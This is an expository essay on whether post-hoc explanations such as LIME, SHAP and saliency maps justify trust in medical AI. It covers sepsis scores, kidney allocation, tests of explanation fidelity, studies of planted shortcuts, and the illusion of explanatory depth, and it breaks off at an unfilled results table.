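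The comparison works only if the experts have done the checking. In 2021, Babic and colleagues reported that most AI-based devices had reached the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale but usually doesn't require a clinical trial. A doctor who assumed that a cleared device had passed the same kind of test as a new drug would therefore often have been wrong. Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on well-designed trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it.

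The sepsis software's area under the curve measures how well it ranks patients, not whether they live longer when doctors see the score. A correct warning changes nothing if the doctor has already started antibiotics. Drug trials normally measure what happens to patients, so anyone who relies on the comparison with drugs should want software trials to do so too. London does ask for such trials, comparing the system with standard care.

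Véliz and colleagues give another reason for randomized trials. Suppose an algorithm exaggerates how serious some tumors are, and surgeons remove tumors that would never have threatened the patients' health. Each patient recovers and looks like a success. Hospitals can discover the overtreatment only by comparing similar patients who were randomly assigned to different care, and none of Durán and Jongsma's four signs would necessarily reveal it.

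### When the hospital or the patients change

Doctors may also learn less from a trial of software than from a trial of a drug. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works the same way over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become less accurate. In their example, a toxic factory causes severe cancers in one zip code, and an algorithm learns to treat doubtful scans from there as serious. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still diagnoses severe cancer in people who live there.

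Moving a model from one hospital to another can do similar damage. One of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during its development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade. Durán and Jongsma also concede that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

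The meaning of an output can change even when the software works exactly as before. Suppose a sepsis test correctly identifies 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without. In a hospital where 300 of every 1,000 tested patients have sepsis, it gives 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 79% of alarms are correct. In a hospital where only 50 of every 1,000 have it, the test gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% are correct. A doctor who moved from the first hospital to the second should trust an alarm much less, but she couldn't learn this from a list of influential inputs.

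Blackman and Veerapen similarly defend black boxes by arguing that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data without knowing how the model works. A sensible-looking explanation can also accompany a wrong output in any hospital. They are right that this problem calls for information about how developers built and tested the model. But the training data can't show changes that came later, such as a factory closing, so somebody also has to keep checking the results.

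### When the doctor thinks her patient is an exception

Even in the hospital where researchers tested it, the software's average accuracy may not apply to a particular patient. Suppose the software is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. It could be right about 855 of the 900 who have healthy kidneys (95%) but only 45 of the 100 who have chronic kidney disease (45%). For a patient with kidney disease, the advertised 90% is badly misleading. The manufacturer could fix this by reporting accuracy separately for each group, but as the groups get more specific, they soon become too small to give reliable figures. There may be no useful figure for a 72-year-old with kidney disease who has just had a seizure, and doctors most need help with unusual patients like this.

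Average accuracy is also weaker evidence in a disagreement than it looks. Suppose the software is right about sepsis 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The software is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse happens in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the software is right 18 times out of 26, or about 69%. The doctor should still lean toward the software, but with less confidence than 90% suggests. In practice the same patients are probably difficult for both, so a hospital would do better to record disagreements and count how often each was right.

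The software could also report its uncertainty, though Durán and Jongsma accept that this can't establish trust by itself. They expect physicians to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and their quality. This can help a doctor catch a mistyped respiratory rate. But if the inputs are correct and the score still surprises her, she has to rely on the kind of intuition that critics of post-hoc explanations warn about.

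Babic and colleagues suggest that users should be able to vary the inputs or add data. This would help her more, although it would show her only how f behaves, not whether f is right. Their example is a computer decision aid for parents whose baby may be born at the limits of viability. The parents and a neonatologist can use it together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. Babic and colleagues also cite evidence that people accept an algorithm's predictions more readily when they can interact with it, which is an advantage only when the predictions deserve to be accepted.

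### What a patient needs to know

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) thinks tested performance can be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctors and patients should make together. He discusses a system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's high accuracy, but not why the system rates this operation as more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm doubts that she can make an informed choice without knowing this.

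She needs more than an accuracy figure. But much of that information, such as her chance of a recurrence after each operation, would come from studies of patients rather than from the model's inner workings. An unfaithful explanation would make the conversation worse. Blackman and Veerapen also complain that many arguments for explainability assume that AI is used alone, as if her doctor had no other evidence to offer.

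The ranking might also contain a value judgment. Véliz and colleagues worry that a recommendation for chemotherapy could reflect a view about how much pain a longer life is worth, and that neither doctor nor patient could detect this in a black box. Durán and Jongsma would have the system list several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects. That lets the patient choose among them, although their order may still reflect values she doesn't share.

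### Tom's place in the kidney queue

When software distributes a scarce treatment, its accuracy doesn't determine whether the distribution is fair. In their 2026 paper, Babic and colleagues imagine that an algorithm has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney, and that he demands to know why. LIME or SHAP could give him a list of influential inputs. They object that this list is supposed to give a motivating reason, meaning what actually produced his position, but doesn't because it comes from an approximation. They say it isn't a good normative reason either, since approximating the algorithm is a technical procedure that doesn't reliably identify moral considerations. They think Tom instead has a claim to a justification that shows why his position is ethically acceptable.

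To write a justification for giving or refusing Tom a kidney, people would consider how much he needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed and whether he could cope with major surgery. They might compare the years of good-quality life that he and other patients would gain. They might also exclude his race and religion, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues don't want to automate this reasoning, because facts alone can't determine which ethical principle should take priority.

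Some decisions won't survive the attempt to justify them. Suppose 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health fill the first 50 places, and 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health fill the rest. Tom is Black and in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, but they consider the defense that a random draw produced the order. A fair draw could in principle have any result. It would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, however, so a hospital that offered this defense would need very good evidence that the draw took place. (They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not for organs in ordinary circumstances.)

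They support their view with an analogy from law. An American appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favors the police, but she reviews his written reasons, not his psychology. Several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same decision.

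The analogy is helpful, but a black box doesn't write an opinion as the trial judge does, so somebody else must supply the reasons that the reviewer will assess. Babic and colleagues also admit that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so some motivating reasons are bad enough to undermine a decision that looks justifiable. If the kidney algorithm used race, Tom's age and health wouldn't make that acceptable, and somebody would have to investigate f to find out whether it did.

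Another of their examples suggests the same thing. They describe a simple, transparent and otherwise fair organ-allocation algorithm that reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less, so understanding isn't sufficient for trust. But the algorithm deserves less trust, and people could find the rule by reading the algorithm, whereas if it had been a black box, they would have had to think of testing for red sports cars.

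### Why rationing dialysis may need a readable model

In 2021, Babic and colleagues thought that where a black box detects abnormal heart rhythms better than a readable model, accuracy mattered a lot and understanding mattered less. They made an exception for rationing, such as a system that used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. There they wanted an interpretable model from the outset, with clear procedures and reasons set in advance, and would accept somewhat lower accuracy for the sake of procedural fairness.

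This seems to conflict with the later kidney-queue case, which is supposed to rely on a justification. Babic and Cohen worked on both papers, and the 2026 paper still favors readable models for critical decisions. It asks for justification because such models are hard to build for images, genetic data and complicated health records. But the considerations in Tom's case are few and can be named in plain words, so a readable formula might well be possible. People would still have to justify the formula, as the red sports car example shows.

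*"Just" accuracy?*, a 2022 paper on rationing, distinguishes explaining a prediction from explaining the decision based on it. A hospital can explain how it used a model's survival prediction to allocate treatment even if nobody can explain how the model made that prediction. For example, a hospital could use a black-box model to estimate kidney damage and a published rule to decide who gets dialysis. People could then challenge the rule, but if the model underestimated kidney damage in one group of patients, that error would carry over into the hospital's decisions.

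*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the stronger position that high-stakes medical AI must be explainable to meet basic standards of legitimacy. Babic and colleagues instead hold that Tom can reasonably demand a good reason for the decision.

### Whether a justification can become a rationalization

If people write the justification after the algorithm has decided, they may just look for a respectable reason, and they will nearly always find one. Suppose five criteria are relevant to the kidney queue, and each is equally likely to favor Tom or the patient just above him, independently of the others. The chance that at least one favors the other patient is 31 in 32. A hospital that could choose its reason afterward could therefore defend almost any order.

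Babic and colleagues reply that writing a justification afterward isn't necessarily a problem, because it claims only to give good reasons for the decision, not to report what caused it. They accept that people can produce false justifications, but argue that a hospital that has to give a reason has at least said something others can challenge. They add that the requirement can make people stop and think, and that it shows respect for a patient who won't get what he needs. They would reconsider giving justifications in any setting where the best case for them was that they placate people.

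Their example of a flu outbreak shows what a serious challenge to a justification would involve. A hospital says that it treats the sickest patients first, but it turns away Black patients four times as often as white patients. The justification may hold if the white patients really are sicker, but it may fail if the hospital's measure is more likely to miss sickness in Black patients than in white patients. Nobody could tell which is true from one patient's justification, so someone has to examine the results for all patients and check how the hospital measured sickness.

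Babic and colleagues also consider a hospital that switches halfway through from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest. The final totals might look racially balanced, but the hospital should say that it switched and why. The same concern applies to Tom. A justification is much less likely to be a rationalization if the hospital stated its criteria and their relative importance before it knew who would benefit, and if it moves patients up the queue when the justification fails. A hospital that states its criteria this way has already written down most of a readable model, which is a good argument for the 2021 position on dialysis.

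A doctor who acts on a sepsis score is in an easier position than the hospital that ranked Tom, because she can justify giving antibiotics by pointing to what happened to earlier patients with similar scores. This isn't a rationalization if the evidence existed before she saw the patient and would have counted against treatment had it turned out differently.

### Explaining the institution behind the software

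Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that neither accuracy scores nor heatmaps can make AI a reliable medical tool, because neither gives doctors a reason to trust the people who designed it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which a patient signs a consent form for delicate surgery because she already trusts the institution of medicine, with its long training, certification, peer oversight and professional codes, and not because the form is informative. Theunissen and Browning therefore propose an institutional explanation, which would give a doctor reasons to rely on the system based on the institution behind it.

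For the sepsis software, such an explanation might identify who chose the training patients, who tested the software independently, who checks its accuracy at this hospital and who can switch it off. These facts would help a doctor decide how much to trust the accuracy figures. But the trust that surgeons have earned doesn't automatically extend to a software company, and Babic and colleagues warn that institutions can abuse trust or exaggerate their credibility. The explanation is also the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether a particular patient is an exception, although she can learn from it whom to call if she thinks he is and whether anyone will look into it.

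## How well explanations match the models they describe

Critics argue that post-hoc explanations may be wrong about the black box, while defenders argue that they can be accurate enough to help. Who is right about a given method depends on how often and how badly its explanations misdescribe real models. Researchers can measure this more directly than most things in medicine because they can retrain a model, deliberately damage it, or run it on as many invented patients as they like.

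### Agreement between the surrogate and the model

To measure fidelity, a researcher runs the black box f and the surrogate h on the same cases, then counts how often they give the same yes-or-no answer or averages the difference between their risk estimates. For a local explanation, the cases should be variants of one patient. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, used several such measures to test whether fidelity differs between groups of people. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, treated both as black boxes, and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate.

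In data on law students, LIME's agreement with a neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. In data on 21,139 intensive care patients, the gap for the worse-served sex was only 0.8 points.

The choice of measure matters a lot, however. When a small decision tree imitated a logistic regression on the intensive care data, its yes-or-no agreement with the regression differed by only 1.2 points between men and women. But its ability to separate the patients the regression predicted would die from the rest, measured by the area under the curve, differed by 8.1 points. High yes-or-no agreement is easy to achieve when a model rarely predicts death. If a black box predicts death for 3 patients in 100, a surrogate that predicts survival for everyone agrees with it 97% of the time, but is useless for the patients the doctor is most worried about.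 A doctor who hears that an explanation has 97% fidelity should ask how that was measured and in which patients.

SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every input. This is weaker evidence for SHAP than it sounds, because its attributions add up to the model's output for the patient by design, whatever the model does for slightly different patients. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep the list of attributions short.

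Uneven fidelity can also hide unfairness. Suppose a black box flags 30% of men and 20% of women as high risk, while its surrogate flags 26% of men and 24% of women. The surrogate is off by 4 points for each sex, but in opposite directions, so an auditor who looks only at the surrogate sees a gap of 2 points instead of 10. Balagopalan and colleagues narrowed some fidelity gaps by giving extra weight to cases the surrogate had got wrong, but they couldn't reliably eliminate the gaps.

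None of these measures would detect the surrogate that lists creatinine when f uses lactate, since its outputs are nearly all correct. Researchers have to change the model or its inputs to test faithfulness.

### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

Training a neural network adjusts numbers called weights, which hold everything the network has learned. If a saliency map describes the network, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map beyond recognition. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using a widely used network for recognizing objects in photographs and smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing. They randomized the large network's weights in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and compared each new map with the original.

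Plain gradients, which record how fast the output changes with each pixel, passed the test. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer, also passed. Guided Backprop, which traces the output back through the network and drops the negative signals on the way, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps together, also failed.

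In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. The networks memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop's maps still highlighted most of each digit. The researchers argue that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

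Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an ordinary image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Such maps may therefore be showing edges in the image. Organs and tumors have edges, so a map of this kind will often look sensible on a scan.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. The method multiplies its gradients by the brightness of the pixels, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. People who judged the maps by eye would have missed the change in those values.

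Failing the weight-randomization test is a reason to reject an explanation method, but passing it is little evidence that the explanations are accurate. A method that computed an arbitrary number for each pixel from the network's weights would pass easily and explain nothing. Researchers still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image network, finds that randomizing the weights changes the maps greatly, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

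Stability is an even poorer guide to whether an explanation matches its model. Babic and colleagues worried about explanations that change when a few pixels do, which researchers measure with a score called max-sensitivity. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomized a network layer by layer, erasing what it had learned. Max-sensitivity hardly changed, while a separate measure of the explanation's errors rose sharply.

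### Deleting the important inputs

Another way to test an explanation is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and see how far the model's output falls. If the output hardly moves, the ranking seems to be wrong.

The three invented models with identical attributions show why a deletion test can mislead. SHAP divided the credit by the same correct rule in all three, but replacing the high lactate with a normal value lowers the risk by SHAP's 0.3 only in model B. A tester might therefore mistakenly conclude that SHAP was wrong about models A and C. The deletion test measures how the risk changes when one input changes, which differs from SHAP's division of credit and is often what a doctor has in mind.

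With images, deletion has an additional problem. A chest X-ray with a gray square over one lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange and not because the network relied on that patch. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after deleting the inputs, so that the gaps are part of its training data. But the retrained model is a different model. Without lactate, it may use creatinine instead and lose no accuracy, even though the original relied heavily on lactate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often use explanations without access to the underlying model, so they couldn't retrain it.

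### A hospital tag planted as a shortcut

The most informative tests use a model whose behavior the researchers already know because they trained it in deliberately. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of children before puberty, so that a network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. In other versions they used a striped pattern or a slight blur in the background, and they repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

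To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images that didn't have it and counted how often the prediction switched to the youngest group. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time. Then they compared saliency maps using a score for visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0, and the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The ideal map here is one that highlights the tag and nothing else. These are the scores for the hand X-rays with the tag (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image):

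| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and the ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the picture, the spurious network's maps highlighted it, but so did the maps of the normal network, which ignored the tag, to a considerable extent. With the dog photographs, the plain gradient was slightly better at highlighting the tag for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). So a highlighted tag on a single X-ray is poor evidence that the network used the tag.

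The bottom row covers someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut and looks only at ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to one. Their scores don't show this very directly, since a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 means that the two networks' maps differed quite a lot. But a hospital has only one network, and without a normal version to compare it with, nobody would know that its maps were unusual. For the blurred background, the methods performed poorly on every measure. This is worrying for medicine, where a shortcut need not be a visible object. The paper cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image.

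The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw no explanation gave the spurious classifier a median of 4. With saliency maps, the median was 3, whether or not people had been warned of a possible shortcut. The maps may have made people a little more doubtful, but a 3 is hardly a rejection. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw a concept-based explanation, which scores how much the output depends on named features, including the planted one.

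*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. The disagreement matters less to a hospital that already suspects a particular shortcut, because it can test for that shortcut without a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues did this to sort their networks, by pasting the tag onto an image and running the network again.

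### When a heat map misses the disease

Radiologists tend to judge a saliency map by whether it marks the disease, but this tests the network and the map together. Suppose a network recognizes collapsed lungs by the drain that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the drain and not the lung, but the radiologist would be happier with a false map that highlighted the lung. When a map misses the disease, the network may have used something else, or the map may be wrong about what the network used, and the radiologist can't tell which from the map alone.

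Two well-known studies of chest X-rays mainly measured whether saliency maps locate disease. Nishanth Arun and colleagues (2021) found that the maps located abnormalities less well than networks trained for that purpose, and Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that they did so less well than a radiologist. Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful to the networks by randomizing the networks' weights, and no method they tried passed all of their checks.

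More recent results vary widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. Yet in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM did well on 912 lung images. On average, the overlap between the map and the radiologists' outline of the lesion was 72% of the total area they covered together. Both studies used Grad-CAM, so the difference must come largely from the networks, the images and the diseases, and a good result for one device is weak evidence that the maps will be accurate for another.

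*PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, had clinicians review 100 Grad-CAM maps. In 95, the highlighted area at least partly matched the expected abnormality. But all 100 maps came from X-rays the network had classified correctly, so the review can't show what the maps look like when the network is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a warning. In nine maps, the clinicians noticed that an artifact in the image had attracted the highlighting. These nine may be the most useful, because the network could have based a correct diagnosis on the artifact, and a developer can check by removing the artifact and running the image again.

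Sometimes the network is the more likely culprit. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a 2023 study of glaucoma, found that most maps emphasized the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as eye doctors do, but only for glaucoma images from the researchers' own dataset. On images from other sources, the networks became less accurate and the match with medical criteria disappeared. The researchers suspect that the two are related. If so, the odd maps may have been accurate reports of networks that were relying on the wrong things, and a doctor who dismissed the maps as faulty would have ignored a real warning. (They also mention that gradient methods can understate the importance of a region once the network's response to it has leveled off.)

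Researchers have to compare the map with the network's predictions, not only with the disease, to separate these possibilities. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* proposes measures for this comparison on brain scans and chest X-rays. Many medical papers don't make the comparison. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, published in August 2026, reports that 31 of 127 studies used Grad-CAM, typically to illustrate where the model was focusing.

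### Why methods disagree

A hospital that doubts one explanation method might run several and see whether they agree. This is already common elsewhere. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal, where a past bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one and against it in the other.

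Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on non-medical data about rearrests, credit, news articles and photographs. When each method ranked the 11 most important words in the news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. For the photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their most important regions, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. Agreement was higher on the rearrest data, partly because any two lists of the top five out of seven inputs must have at least three in common. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

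Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen people who work with black-box models. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or admitted they had no way to decide between the explanations. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that people can deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

Conflicting explanations can both be correct, though. In the linear model, each unit of lactate adds 0.05 to the risk. For a patient whose lactate equals the reference average, SHAP assigns lactate a value of zero, because his lactate doesn't set him apart from the reference group. The gradient is 0.05, because his risk would rise by that much for each extra unit of lactate. A doctor who saw both numbers without labels would think one of them was wrong.

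Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular explanation methods all fit a simple linear model to the black-box model in some neighborhood of the case being explained. The eight include LIME, the regression version of SHAP, plain gradients and covering one part of the input at a time. The methods differ in which cases count as the neighborhood and in how they measure the linear model's error. For example, LIME and SHAP switch findings on and off, while SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to every input.

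From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. If even the best straight-line model of f is wrong by at least 10 points for some patient, then every straight-line explanation is wrong by at least that much for some patient, however well it fits near the patient it was made for. The theorem assumes only that the measure of misfit is zero exactly when the explanation and f agree. It doesn't rule out an accurate explanation when f is linear, since one line can then be right everywhere. It also doesn't identify where the large error occurs, which could be for a patient much like the one being explained or for a combination of values that no living person has.

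Local explanations can still be useful despite the theorem, but no method is best until someone has said which changes to the patient's data matter. If a doctor wants to know how small measurement errors affect the score, the explanation should match the model for small changes. If she wants to know what the score would be without the infection's main signs, it should match the model for much larger ones. Han and colleagues also recommend an easy test of whether a method can recover f exactly when f is as simple as the explanation. They add that, to their knowledge, LIME software doesn't set aside any of the variants to test the fit, so it may fit chance patterns in a small sample. Their framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM, so these results don't apply to the heat maps that many medical papers print.

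Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. Doctors would probably welcome more consistent explanations. But SHAP and a linear fit with equal weights agree perfectly on invented model A, and neither shows that the risk depends on having both findings.

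### What an attribution can't tell a doctor about the model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that the problem illustrated by the three invented models is general. They consider a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed within some range around the patient's value, for example whether the risk would go up or down. Their main result is that, for many common methods, she can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

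Two models can have the same SHAP values for a patient but respond differently to a change in that patient's condition, even when they use only one finding. Suppose the models use only lactate, the patient's lactate is 4, and the reference patient's is 1. In model D, the risk is 0.2 at a lactate of 1 and rises by 0.1 per unit, reaching 0.5 at 4. In model E, the risk also starts at 0.2, but it rises to 0.6 at 3 and then falls by 0.1 per unit, also reaching 0.5 at 4. Lactate's SHAP value is 0.3 in both models, since that is the difference in predicted risk between this patient and the reference patient. If the patient's lactate rose from 4 to 5, the risk would rise to 0.6 in model D and fall to 0.4 in model E.

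The theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for a reference patient. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions, which their users often see as a reason to trust them. Completeness is part of the problem because it ties the attributions to the patient's distance from the reference patient, while the doctor wants to know how the model behaves for patients similar to her own.

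The proof assumes that the reference data include at least some values outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes a type of model whose output can bend in many places, as that of a neural network of reasonable size can. A random forest's output changes in steps rather than along slopes, so the sepsis software may not meet the second assumption as stated, but a forest could approximate both model D and model E with small steps.

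"No better than guessing" describes the worst case. Any rule that a user applies to the attributions will fail for some models, but not necessarily for all of them. Attributions may be more reliable for real models than for model E. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a range of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. As an example of unreliable inference, they cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. Even a value of exactly zero doesn't imply this, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

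Attributions do reveal how a linear model responds. If the developer has built the model so that the risk never falls as lactate rises, model E is ruled out, but the doctor then learns the answer from the design and not from the attribution. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. At the patient's value, it is +0.1 in model D and −0.1 in model E.

The more slowly a model's slope can change, the farther from the patient its gradient stays useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if f could be any polynomial, its gradient at one point gives no useful information about its outputs elsewhere, because some polynomial will match that gradient and also pass through any other chosen points. If there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, the gradient does narrow the range of possible outputs. If the slope in model D is 0.1 at a lactate of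 4, and the manufacturer can guarantee that it never changes by more than 0.05 per unit, then the risk at 5 must lie between 0.575 and 0.625. A defender of approximate explanations needs a stated range like this, and calculating it requires a fact about f that no list of attributions contains.

The crudest method that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, running the model many times with different inputs, is also the most dependable. Entering a lactate of 4.5 distinguishes model D, where the risk is 0.55, from model E, where it is 0.45. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this method can outperform many elaborate attribution methods once the user has defined her question precisely. That condition is hard to meet with the sepsis software, because nobody can try every combination of 22 inputs at the bedside. The manufacturer would have to find out which questions doctors ask, such as whether one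 suspect reading caused an alarm, and let them test those directly.

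## Whether explanations make people overrate their understanding

A doctor may feel sure she knows how a model responds to changed inputs even if she has never tested it. The charge of ersatz understanding depends on explanations producing this feeling. Babic, Gerke and colleagues cited no experiment showing this effect, but psychologists and computer scientists have run several relevant ones.

### Comparing a rating with a test

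Ylikoski (2009) argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding is an ability, not an experience. Someone who understands a thing can work out what would happen if something about it changed. Researchers can therefore test people's understanding of a black box by asking them to predict its output for new cases. They can then compare the results with people's ratings of their own understanding.

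Suppose doctors who see only a model's scores rate their understanding at 3 out of 7 and predict 4 of 10 new scores correctly. A second group also sees attributions and rates its understanding at 5. If the second group predicts 7 of 10 scores correctly, the attributions gave those doctors some functional understanding. If it still predicts only 4, the extra two points reflect ersatz understanding. The rating is 5 in both cases, so a study that collected only ratings could not distinguish them.

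A comparison group that sees no explanations matters because people may overrate their understanding even without them. Some researchers instead ask the same people to rate their understanding again after a test. A drop suggests that the first rating was too high, but it doesn't show that the explanation inflated it.

A test of how well doctors predict a model's outputs can overstate what they learned from its explanations. If the model mostly behaves as medical textbooks suggest, a doctor can predict many of its outputs from her training without learning anything from the explanations. A good test would include patients for whom the model departs from the textbooks, for example because it lowers its risk estimate when the white-cell count is slightly raised.

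### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, worked. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated themselves on a seven-point scale and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. The ratings fell, and according to Ylikoski many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

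Two of the causes they proposed seem to apply to a list of attributions. People who can name the parts of a device tend to assume they also know how the parts work. And an explanation has no obvious end, so people can't easily check whether they have all of it. A doctor who can name the findings on such a list may not notice that it leaves out how they combine.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in the same year that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it strongly influences which explanations people accept. He attributed this sense partly to overconfidence and to hindsight, which makes an outcome seem obvious once people know it. Ylikoski objects that Trout cited no studies of explanation and relied on a general bias toward overconfidence that other researchers have disputed. This objection does not apply to Keil's experiments,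 in which he found an effect specific to explanations.

Ylikoski still sees the feeling of understanding as useful, even if it is sometimes wrong, because it helps people judge when they know enough to stop looking. A false feeling of understanding could harm a patient by making a doctor stop too soon. If she thinks she understands why a sepsis score is high, she may not check the respiratory rate for a typing error.

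However, these ratings need careful interpretation for two reasons. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so people may lower their ratings partly out of general humility and not because they discovered a particular gap. And *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who are asked how a device works may answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it. A doctor who rates her understanding highly might then be right about her functional understanding and wrong only about the mechanism. Defenders of post-hoc explanations could accept that if she can predict the model's outputs.

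### Lenders who had to predict the model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP. Participants played private lenders choosing borrowers. A random forest of 100 trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, with red cells for values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells for values that lowered it. They could also invent a borrower and see the prediction.

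Forty people from a university mailing list took part under supervision, and 107 crowd workers took part online. On the seven-point scale, a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs, and a 7 meant also understanding how they might interact. The average ratings were:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
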